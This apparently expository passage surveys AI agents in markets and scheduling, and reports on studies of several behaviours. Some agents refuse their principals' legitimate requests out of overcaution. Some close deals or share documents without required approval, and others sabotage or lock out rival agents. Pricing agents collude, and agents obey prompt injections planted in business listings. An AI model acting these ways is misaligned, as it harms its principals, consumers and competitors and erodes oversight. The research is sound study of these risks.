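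However, haggling is harder to fit into a fixed format than choosing hotels from a catalog. The bike seller would accept $15 less for a pickup today, but her offer gets through the filter only if the format has a field for such a discount. If it doesn't, the two sides lose the extra $10 of surplus from an early pickup. A fixed format is most likely to block trades that its designers didn't anticipate.

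The third defense is a hard limit in program code, such as one that blocks any sale below the seller's $40 minimum. Liu tested such a limit on Qwen3.5-9B, along with two sets of written instructions. The first was a checklist of the agent's duties. The second was a set of rules from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) that require the agent to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger.

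| Added protection | Deals | Broke the limit | Acted without approval | Revealed private information | Obeyed a planted instruction | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 4% | 12% | 54% | 57% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties | 55% | 3% | 8% | 49% | 20% | 30% |
| Rules of distrust | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 10% | 23% |
| Limits in code | 54% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 35% | 33% |

The code guard reduced the deal rate by 5 points, though many of the lost deals may have been ones the agent had no right to make. It did nothing to stop leaks, because it checked only actions, not messages. The figures for planted instructions are rough, since two more runs without protection gave 46% and 47% instead of the original 57%.

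A hard limit is worth having, but an agent can obey it and still get the seller no more than her minimum, for example by revealing that she would accept $40 and then selling for $40.

The fourth defense is to require the principal's approval before the agent commits. In Liu's test, getting approval took only one turn because the simulated principal answered at once. A real seller may take hours, and by then the buyer may have found another bike. Agents also closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. After a principal had tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements met the old limit but not the new one. Program code should therefore check the offer against the current limit and block any commitment without a recorded approval of that exact offer.

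### How suspicious an agent should be

An agent that never concedes is safe from most manipulation but makes almost no deals. In Liu's test, one such program reached agreement in 3% of scenarios. The rules of distrust had a milder effect, cutting Qwen3.5-9B's deal rate by more than half.

An overly cautious agent can also fail its own principal by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi gave 13 models private briefings and had another model pressure them to reveal information or make concessions. They also included ordinary requests from the principal, such as summarizing the principal's own notes. Nine models failed in at most 20% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. GPT-5 also leaked the most in ConVerse, so a model that is far too guarded in one setting can still reveal far too much in another.

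Li and Shi tried several prompts and training methods, but each reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. They conclude that the trade-off is structural. POLAR-Bench is evidence against this, because GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 both kept protected facts secret and shared most of what the task required. Their success is stronger evidence than Li and Shi's failure to improve mostly small models. However, POLAR-Bench made the task easier by stating what was private.

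Developers of leading models have still run into a similar trade-off. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest than Opus 4.7 but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Commercial models seem to agree too readily. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on scheduling and purchases. The models finished nearly every task but often secured substantially less value for their users than they could have.

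An agent can distrust claims without rejecting good offers. If the buyer's agent offers $58 and says that another seller is asking $50, the seller's agent can see that $58 is better than the repair shop's $40 without deciding whether the other seller exists. Liu's careful program reached agreement in 82% of scenarios with no breaches by sharing useful evidence, appealing when a company refused, and asking before it went beyond its authority. Liu wrote the program knowing how the test worked, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not what a product would achieve.

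### What structured bids remove and what they leave

Allowing both agents to send only prices, dates and other fixed fields prevents most manipulation through language. Neither side can plant an instruction, flatter the other, invent a rival offer or mention a diagnosis. Formatting only the incoming messages, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do, offers weaker protection because the agent can still reveal its bargaining limit in a reply.

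The numbers an agent offers can also reveal its limit. Suppose the buyer's agent always moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit, like the fixed rule in TERMS-Bench. With a limit of $70, it might offer $40, then $49, then $55.30. The steps are $9 and $6.30, so the second is 70% of the first. If the pattern continues, the steps add up to $9 / (1 − 0.7) = $30. The seller's agent can add that to the first offer of $40 and get the $70 limit after three offers. Varying the step sizes at random would make this harder. Liu's scores don't count leaks of this kind.

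The format can't stop a seller from lying in a field, for example by entering "excellent" for a bike with bad brakes. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a false offer may even look more credible without the pushy language that would have aroused suspicion. About three-quarters of the harmful actions that got through both of their filters involved real products that the customer didn't need. Reputation systems, platform checks and fraud law have to deal with such cases, as they do when people trade.

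Limiting agents to structured offers doesn't make them bargain better. Liang and Xu found the same broad patterns in their supply-contract experiment when agents could send only structured offers. In the grocery experiment, the better-informed side still got the worse deal without messages when GPT-5.2 played both sides. Removing messages can also prevent sales. When it didn't know the buyer's limit, the seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues had trained for profit closed 63% of its deals with messages and 2.5% without them.

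## What happens when many agents compete for one item?

Most of the agents described so far bargained with a single counterparty. When several agents want the same item, each also has to decide when to act, and the best time depends on small details of the rules. The first bidding software that millions of people used showed this in the late 1990s.

eBay's automatic bidder asks for one number, the most a principal would pay. It raises the principal's bid by the smallest step that keeps them in the lead and stops at that number. The winner pays about one step more than the second-highest maximum, much as in a second-price auction, where an honest bid is the best one. eBay therefore advised people to enter their true maximum early. Many of them waited until the last seconds instead, which is called sniping.

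### How an auction ends

Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a camera and her only rival would pay $80. The rival enters $40 in eBay's automatic bidder, rather than his full $80 as eBay intended, and goes higher only when somebody outbids him. If she enters $100 on Monday, he raises his bid step by step to $80, and she pays about $81. If she enters $100 five seconds before the end, he has no time to respond, and she pays about $41.

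Amazon ran auctions at the time under similar rules, except that an auction could end only after ten minutes without a bid. The rival would have had ten minutes to answer a late bid, so waiting would have gained her nothing. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 auctions on each site, half for computers and half for antiques.

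| Auctions with a bid in the | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Last five minutes, computers | 40% | About 3% |
| Last five minutes, antiques | 59% | About 3% |
| Last minute, both | 37% | 0.4% |
| Last ten seconds, both | 12% | 0% |

The two sites may have attracted different people, but that can't easily explain why experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, then ran controlled experiments and found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

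Sniping is risky because late bids sometimes fail to arrive. In a survey by Roth and Ockenfels, 86% of late bidders said they had at least once started a bid that came too late. Even esnipe, a service that placed last-second bids automatically, failed to deliver 4.5% of them in September 2000. Each lost bid can lower the price, so when all bidders wait, they in effect collude against the seller, even if none of them intends to.

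Language models respond to the ending rule in the same way. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had copies of GPT-4o bid in a simplified eBay. With a fixed ending, the winner made their decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When a late bid extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. A platform that wants agents to bid early can therefore prevent most late decisive bids by extending the auction after a late bid, without changing the agents.

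### Magentic Marketplace

Speed can matter even more when agents shop by conversation, because an agent may accept an offer before the others arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market that Microsoft released as open-source software. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another.

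A typical customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched the listings and wrote to restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, which only the restaurants' agents knew. It then received proposals with prices and paid for one.

A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements, and a full match was worth twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them from the right restaurant was worth $22 to the customer. A customer who paid $10 there gained $12, while one who paid $10 at a restaurant without the required live music lost $10. Bansal and colleagues defined consumer welfare as the sum of these gains and losses across all customers. In the ideal outcome, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements.

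They tested nine models, from small open ones such as Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the ideal. All the models did worse when the agents had to search for themselves, but the leading ones still beat a simple rule of ignoring amenities and buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

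Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may overstate the problem. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this didn't improve its results. These findings cast doubt on the hope that agents will help people by considering far more options than a person could.

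Depending on the model and the market, the agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors' proposals, taking the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first.

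The 10- to 30-fold figure compares how often agents accepted early and late proposals. It doesn't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win, which matters more to a customer. If all the proposals are about equally good, taking the first one is sensible. But agents that stop at the first acceptable offer give restaurants more reason to speed up their replies than to lower their prices. Stopping early may also help explain why longer lists did harm, since an agent that writes to more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to hear from one of them first.

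Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rivals, and prompt injections of two strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but a strong injection raised the average number of payments to the manipulative restaurant to 1.6 out of a possible 3. With GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two open models. Resistance to manipulation apparently doesn't prevent hasty acceptance, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to fool and among the quickest to accept an offer.

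Nobody appears to have repeated this test with the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still favor the first reply. The closest evidence is about the order of a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, each shown in two orders. Five small models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever orders the list largely determines which hotel they book. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave more weight to the hotels themselves.

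That is only partly reassuring, and the problem has probably not disappeared. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace also ignored list order, but they were still quick to accept the first proposal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shoppers, reports a strong bias toward options that come first. In simulated trading, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market anchors the offers that agents on the other side then make.

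Even without a better model, a principal can use ordinary program code to hold back all proposals for ten minutes and then show them to the agent together, in random order. A restaurant that replies in two seconds then has no advantage over one that takes five minutes.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

In a sealed-bid auction, the operator must wait for every bid before choosing a winner. The agents still have to bid well, and how well they bid depends on the auction format.

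Shah and colleagues had five models bid in seven kinds of auction, with three bidders in each. They told each bidder what the item was worth to it and instructed it to maximize its expected profit. The table shows the average error in four of the seven kinds, as a share of the average ideal bid. The human figures are reconstructions from the summary statistics of older experiments, so only large differences between them and the models' figures mean much.

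| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | 25% | 28% | 24% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, sealed | 6% | 9% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, sealed, related values | 9% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Rising price, related values | 4% | 1% | 6% | – | – |

"Related values" means that an item worth a lot to one bidder is probably worth a lot to the others too.

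The first-price auction was the hardest of the four for people and for the three older models. With three bidders and values spread evenly from $0 to $49, the ideal bid is two-thirds of what the item is worth to the bidder, so an agent that values the item at $30 should bid $20. The three older models usually bid more than this, so they paid too much when they won. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini usually bid less than the item was worth to them, while people tend to bid more.

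GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, played the sealed-bid formats almost perfectly. In the rising-price auction, it stated the correct strategy but never completed the procedure of deciding at each step whether to stay in, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids for it.

Even GPT-5-mini bid badly when the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of that value, as when three dealers bid on a box of old records to resell. The dealer with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of three estimates is usually too high, so bidders should bid less to allow for this. GPT-5-mini's error was 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version, and the other models did worse. People who use an agent to buy things for resale should be particularly careful.

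A rising price helps weak bidders most. In *Engineering Simplicity*, bidders valued items at up to $49. Google's Gemma 3 27B underbid by an average of $5.30 in a sealed second-price auction, but by only $0.30 when the price rose on a clock. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from $3.30 to $0.50. The clock only replaced one hard question, how much to bid, with a series of easy ones about whether to stay in at the current price. It gave the models no new information, because they couldn't see when rivals dropped out.

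Where a platform can't change the format, a better prompt may help. Errors roughly halved when the prompt explained what would happen if a bid won or lost. But prompts that told agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made them play worse overall. A principal who tells an agent to outguess its rivals may therefore get worse bids, at least where honest bidding is the best strategy. More capable models bid close to their true values without such help.

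Newer models still differ widely when the ideal bid is harder to work out. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had eleven of them compete as merchants for customers' orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and earned $2,614, while one version of Claude Opus 4.6 won 68% but earned $2,769 because it made more on each sale. GPT-5.4 earned $266 at its default setting, with no extra reasoning, and $1,936 at high effort. A firm can therefore gain a lot by paying for more computing on each bid, without switching models.

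### When the agents stop competing

All of this assumes that the agents compete. They may instead collude, keeping prices high or bids low together, with or without an explicit agreement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over many rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Changing a few innocent-looking phrases in the prompt affected how high prices went, and the agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war.

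The same paper extends the experiment to auctions, where colluding bidders would keep bids low. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments, and another included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both reminders are true, and a firm could write either without thinking of collusion, so a regulator who read the prompts might find nothing wrong with them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) found the same tendency in newer models. Between three and eight agents bought goods at a wholesale price of 10 and resold them, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public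 board of listings.

A public board is enough to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose three sellers each charge $20 for an item that costs them $10, and 90 customers a day split evenly between them. Each seller earns 30 × $10 = $300 a day. If one cuts its price to $19 and the others take a day to notice, it sells to all 90 customers and earns $810 that day. If the others match the cut within a second, it still has only 30 customers and earns $270. When rivals can see and match a price cut that quickly, the seller who makes it earns less than before.

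American antitrust law may be hard to apply for the same reason. It generally punishes agreements between competitors, and firms that merely follow one another's public prices usually don't break it. The private messages in Anthropic's first version would be strong evidence of an agreement, but the second version produced none.

The experiment made collusion easy, because the sellers had the same costs and met again every round. Someone who sells one bike has no next round in which to reward or punish a rival. Hotels and airlines compete every day and can see each other's prices, so collusion between their agents seems a more realistic danger. Auctions offer some protection if the operator keeps the bids secret afterwards, since an agent can't match a bid it never sees.

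### Why copies of one model act alike

Two agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice when their instructions and situation are also the same, even when thousands of other choices would work. They differ only in what they have read, the software around them and some randomness in how the model picks its words, whereas two human shopkeepers differ in temperament, experience and mood.

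Anthropic gives several examples of agents making the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents that could write stories about anything repeatedly used the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game where players earn more by cooperating, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another in the same round.

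This similarity makes tacit collusion easier, because an agent considering a price of $20 can expect its rivals to arrive at $20 too. It can also cause crowding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, each agent wrote a program that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Personal agents could flood a restaurant's booking page in the same way, then all move on to the same second choice.

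Agents from different companies, with different principals, would behave less alike than this. A designer can also add variety, for example by having each agent wait a random number of seconds or choose at random between two restaurants its principal likes equally.

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible goals and no rule to decide between them. Three copies of one model shared a server, each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs and escalated, undoing one another's work and sometimes locking the others out. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

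With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never ended. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability also allowed them to use force sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In some runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. This was peaceful, but an agent that drops its principal's instructions because of a rule it agreed on with rivals may be breaking its duty of obedience. It should at least ask its principal first. A rule that everyone knows in advance would avoid both the fight and the improvised settlement.

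### One restaurant table and five agents

Suppose a popular restaurant has one reservation left for Friday at 8 and will release it at noon. Five people have told their agents to get it. The table shows the most each person would pay for the reservation, on top of the meal, and how long each agent takes to respond.

| Person | Reservation price | Agent's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $80 | 0.90 seconds |
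| Ben | $60 | 0.40 seconds |
| Chloe | $45 | 0.05 seconds |
| Dev | $30 | 0.20 seconds |
| Ella | $20 | 0.70 seconds |

The restaurant's agent could haggle with all five at once, but it would need a reliable way to record that the table is booked. The platform in *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market run by agents, keeps such a record, including each item's owner and the deals agents have committed to. Four fixed rules would decide who gets the table without any haggling.

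**First come, first served.** Chloe's agent answers first, so she gets the table for free. Ana could rent a faster agent for $30 and still be $50 better off if it got the table, but Chloe could then pay for a faster one too. This rule at least favored people who cared enough to be ready at noon when they did their own booking, but with agents it favors whoever has the fastest software. The money people spend on speed goes to neither the restaurant nor the other diners.

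In a **lottery**, the restaurant accepts entries until 12:10 and draws one at random. Each person has a 20% chance, and the table is worth an average of $47 to the winner. Entering faster no longer improves an agent's chance, but entering from extra accounts does. If Dev's agent enters under six names, there are ten entries, his chance rises to 60%, and everyone else's falls to 10%. The average value to the winner drops to $38.50. The restaurant therefore needs to check that each entry belongs to a different person, for example by comparing names with identity documents at the door.

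In a **sealed-bid auction**, each agent submits one bid by 12:10, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ana gets the table for $60, which goes to the restaurant. Bidding faster doesn't help, and neither do extra accounts, because a second bid from Ana could only raise the price she pays. The main objection is that having more money does help. Ana may want the table most, or she may just be richer than Ella, whose birthday it is.

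The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to stop a race for speed on stock exchanges. One company had spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that saved roughly three thousandths of a second. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) explains that orders within an interval count as simultaneous. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), all trades in a batch happen at the end of the interval and at a single price.

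For one table released at noon, a single ten-minute batch works like the sealed-bid auction, and Ana wins at $60 if the restaurant sets the price at the highest losing bid. The difference appears when tables come free at unpredictable times. Suppose somebody cancels at a random moment. With first come, first served, Chloe's agent would always beat Ana's because it is 0.85 seconds faster. If the restaurant instead runs a batch every ten minutes, those 0.85 seconds matter only when the cancellation comes so close to the end of a batch that Chloe's agent can still bid and Ana's can't. The chance of that is 0.85 / 600, or about 1 in 700.

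| Rule | Who gets the table | Price | What speed buys | What money buys | What extra accounts buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Chloe | $0 | The table | A faster agent | More attempts |
| Lottery | Anyone, 20% each | $0 | Nothing | More accounts | More chances |
| Sealed-bid auction | Ana | $60 | Nothing | The table | Nothing |
| Batch auction | Ana | $60 | Almost nothing | The table | Nothing |

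Batches make people wait. Someone whose agent asks at 12:01 hears nothing until 12:10 and may lose a table elsewhere in the meantime. Ten minutes is a reasonable wait for a Friday dinner reservation but much too long for a taxi in the rain. The interval only has to be long compared with the differences in speed between agents, so a few seconds might be enough for the taxi.

A restaurant that dislikes auctions can also combine a batch with a lottery, by collecting requests for ten minutes and then drawing one. This removes the advantage of speed and money, provided the identity check works. It seems the best choice for a restaurant that wants its regular customers to feel fairly treated, while an auction is better for one that wants the revenue or wants the table to go to whoever would pay most.

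Resale undermines the two free rules. Chloe would pay only $45 for the table, so she and Ana both gain if she can sell Ana her free booking for $60. An operator with fifty accounts could do this every night without intending to use any of the bookings. The restaurant would earn nothing extra, and Ella would have even less chance of a table.

### Laws against ticket and reservation bots

Concert ticket sales have had this problem for years. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which became law in the United States in December 2016, forbids getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep their queues fair. It also forbids reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were bought that way. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general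 can enforce it.

They were slow to do so. The commission brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers who had used software and large numbers of accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to over $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

Enforcement picked up in 2025, after President Trump ordered the commission to apply the law rigorously. That August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, accusing it of using thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year. According to the complaint, 49 accounts bought 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six per person. In September the commission also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits. Both cases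 mainly concerned brokers' use of many accounts rather than fast software.

The BOTS Act does not cover restaurant tables. New York passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. It bars third-party services from listing or selling a reservation without the restaurant's written agreement. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, which may be enough to deter a resale website that lists hundreds of tables. There seem to have been no prominent penalties so far, so the law's effect probably depends on whether such websites withdraw voluntarily.

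Neither law forbids a person from using an agent. Under the BOTS Act, legality depends on whether the agent gets around a control. An agent can probably wait in the queue and buy two tickets for its principal legally. It would probably break the law if it defeated a test meant to keep software out or opened a second account to exceed the ticket limit, even if its principal only wanted to see the show. A developer should block those actions in code, because an agent told to get tickets by any means may try them without asking.

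New York's law doesn't restrict Chloe's use of a fast agent as long as she eats the dinner herself. It makes booking tables to resell them less profitable, but five diners who each want the table for themselves would still have their agents race for it at noon. Only the restaurant or its booking platform can end that race, by choosing a rule that doesn't reward speed.

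## Can agents schedule fairly when no money changes hands?

Colleagues who need to meet are bargaining over the time, even though they seldom pay one another for a better one. A time that suits one person is often inconvenient for another, and each agent has access to its own principal's calendar and preferences but can only guess at the others'. Since people usually pay nothing to get the time they want, an agent can help its principal by making them look busier than they are.

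Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem are all free at 9, 11 and 3, and a scheduler picks the time most of them can make. Ana likes 9 best, so her agent reports that she is busy at 11 and 3, and the scheduler picks 9. But if Ben's agent also reports only 11 and Cem's reports only 3, the scheduler can't find a time that works for everyone, even though all three people are free at all three times. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994) compare this to chicken in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*. In chicken, each player refuses to give way and hopes the other will.

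An agent with a strict rule against lying shouldn't do this, but the rule is hard to apply to calendars. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that being available is not well defined, because people can move some of their plans and some people are more willing to do so than others. If Ana has a gym class at 11 that she could skip, saying she is "busy" is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

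### Why three times are harder than two

When only two times are possible, the group can vote, and nobody gains by voting for the time they like less. With three possible times, someone can gain by not voting for their favorite. Suppose two colleagues vote for 9, two vote for 11 and Cem votes for 3, his favorite, with ties going to the earlier time. The meeting is then set for 9. If Cem prefers 11 to 9, he does better by voting for 11.

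Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a cleverer rule can't solve this problem. Their theorem applies if at least three times can win, people may rank the times in any order, and the rule chooses from those rankings alone, without payments or chance. The only rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets the time they report as their favorite. (Top trading cycles, the rule for swapping books, escapes the theorem because the readers don't share one outcome.)

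The theorem doesn't show that lying often helps the liar. Cem has to guess how the others will vote, and if he guesses wrong, he may get a worse meeting time than if he had voted honestly. An agent that has arranged fifty meetings with the same colleagues can guess much better than he can, so agents may well make the problem worse.

Relaxing one of the conditions can help. A lottery that picks one person to choose the time gives no one a reason to lie, but it leaves the choice to luck. If everyone likes a time less the further it is from their favorite, the scheduler can pick the middle favorite. With favorites of 9 a.m., 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., that is 11, and Ana, who wants 9, can't make the meeting earlier by claiming to want 8. But this fails for a parent who would happily meet at 9 or at 4 and hates everything in between. The remaining option is payment, which can be in points instead of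 money.

### Paying with points

Suppose the meeting can take place in slot A or slot B, and each person reports how many points each slot is worth to them.

| | Slot A | Slot B | Pivot payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Cem | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 7 |

A scheduler that adds up the reports picks B, by 13 to 10. Ana can change the result by claiming A is worth 14 to her.

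Pivot payments remove the temptation by making each person pay for the loss their report causes the others. Without Ben, A would have won by 10 to 6. His report moves the meeting to B, so Ana loses 10, Cem gains 6, and Ben pays their net loss of 4. Without Cem, A would have won by 10 to 7, so Cem pays 3. Ana's report doesn't change the outcome, so she pays nothing. If she claims 14, A wins, Ben and Cem lose 13 between them, and she pays 13 for a slot worth 10 to her.

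As in a second-price auction, Ana can't change the price she would pay, so she does best by telling the truth. This protects the group from one liar but not from two. If Ben and Cem each claim that B is worth 11, B would still win if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. If A were worth 20 to Ana, they could beat her in the same way by each claiming 21. Two agents built on the same model might make such claims without communicating.

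The scheduler also can't return the 7 points to the group, because people could then gain by lying. Suppose it splits the points equally, so each person gets 2.33. If Ana claims 12 instead of 10, B still wins by 13 to 12, but Ben loses 6 points and Cem loses 5, so Ana's equal share rises to 3.67. Ephrati and colleagues therefore have the system keep the points and give everyone the same new allowance at fixed intervals, whatever they reported.

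### What repeated meetings do to a point budget

Points have value only because they give influence over later meetings. In the system that Ephrati and colleagues designed, nobody may report more points for a slot than they have left. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem start with 15 points each, receive no more for a month, and have the same preferences at every meeting.

| Meeting | Reports for A | Reports for B | Winner | Points left: Ana, Ben, Cem |
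|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 + 6 | B | 15, 11, 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 + 6 | B | 15, 7, 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 + 6 | B | 15, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 + 6 | A | 6, 3, 6 |

By the fourth meeting, Ben can report only 3, and Ana finally gets her slot. B would still have been worth more to the group, but the budget has produced a rough rotation, which many people would find fairer than Ana losing every time.

It also brings back a reason to lie. If Ana claims 12 at the first two meetings, she still loses both and pays nothing, but Ben pays 6 each time and Cem pays 5. They start the third meeting with 3 and 5 points, so she gets slot A a meeting earlier than she otherwise would. She takes a risk, because a claim above 13 would win and cost her 13 points. The proof that honesty is best covers one decision at a time and counts each point paid as a fixed loss, so it doesn't rule out this trick. It also doesn't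 cover an employee who is leaving on Friday, whose agent has no reason to save points.

More frequent allowances would make it harder to drain a rival's budget but would also weaken the rotation. Either way, a stronger agent keeps the forecasting advantage it had with the virtual credits for holiday homes.

### Thirty years of calendar agents

The first researchers mostly studied how agents could find a common time at all. In the early 1990s, Sandip Sen and Edmund Durfee compared agents that proposed one time with agents that proposed several, and agents that answered only yes or no with agents that suggested alternatives. Agents that show more of their calendars tend to settle a meeting in fewer rounds, but they reveal more about the people they represent. Openness may not always help, though. *Multi-agent meeting scheduling*, an early set of experiments, found that performance was more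 stable when agents tried to keep their calendars and preferences private.

Ephrati and colleagues also considered honesty, and offered three versions of their system. In the simplest, people assign points to the hours of the week once, and the system books each meeting as it comes in. This can waste good hours. In one of their examples, two people prefer the first of two slots, by 11 and 33 points, and a third has no preference. The person with the 11-point preference meets the third person in the first slot, so a later meeting of all three has to take the second. The total is 11 points, but booking the meetings in the opposite order would have given 44.

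In the second version, people assign points for each meeting separately, because someone may like evening meetings, but not with a particular colleague. In the third, they judge whole schedules, which avoids the waste but quickly becomes impossible for a person to do, because even five meetings can fit into 16 slots in 524,160 ways if no two share a slot.

All three need what the paper calls a closed system, such as a company that can see everyone's calendar, control the points and require people to attend. In a variant for people who want more privacy, the system signs a receipt for each meeting it books, and an agent must show the receipt to rule out a time. That would stop Ana from inventing a meeting, but she couldn't prove she had a dentist's appointment, because the receipts cover only meetings. The variant also gives a weaker guarantee of honesty, since telling the truth is the best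 strategy only if everyone else does too.

The best-known trial ran at the University of Southern California from June to December 2000. About a dozen agents called Electric Elves rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a research group, as Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recount in *Electric Elves*. The agents worked as a team and had no reason to deceive each other. They made some spectacular mistakes anyway, which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) list in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*:

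- One agent canceled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples.
- Another got no answer from its principal within the time limit and wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
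- One volunteered its principal for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The first version of the agents waited indefinitely for their principals to answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then replaced the learned rules with a planner that weighed the risk of a wrong decision against the disruption of keeping people waiting. The planner might ask the principal, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, and ask again before deciding. Principals could also forbid particular actions. The new agents made thousands of decisions over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible.

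Crawford and Veloso (2006), in *Mechanism design for multi-agent meeting scheduling*, studied whether agents report preferences honestly when many meetings arrive over time. An agent may hide that its principal likes 9 o'clock today to keep that hour free for a more important meeting tomorrow. They showed that asking agents about whole schedules helps with such problems. But if agents can also declare when their principals are free, few mechanisms both reward honesty and leave nobody worse off for taking part.

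None of these systems became a common product, although Milind Tambe, who led the Elves group, expected in 2001 that similar systems would be on the market soon. They probably required too much effort from people for too little benefit. A point system needs numbers from every participant for every meeting, and it stops working when a meeting includes a client from another company. Meanwhile, shared calendars let colleagues see each other's free hours and settle most meetings with one message.

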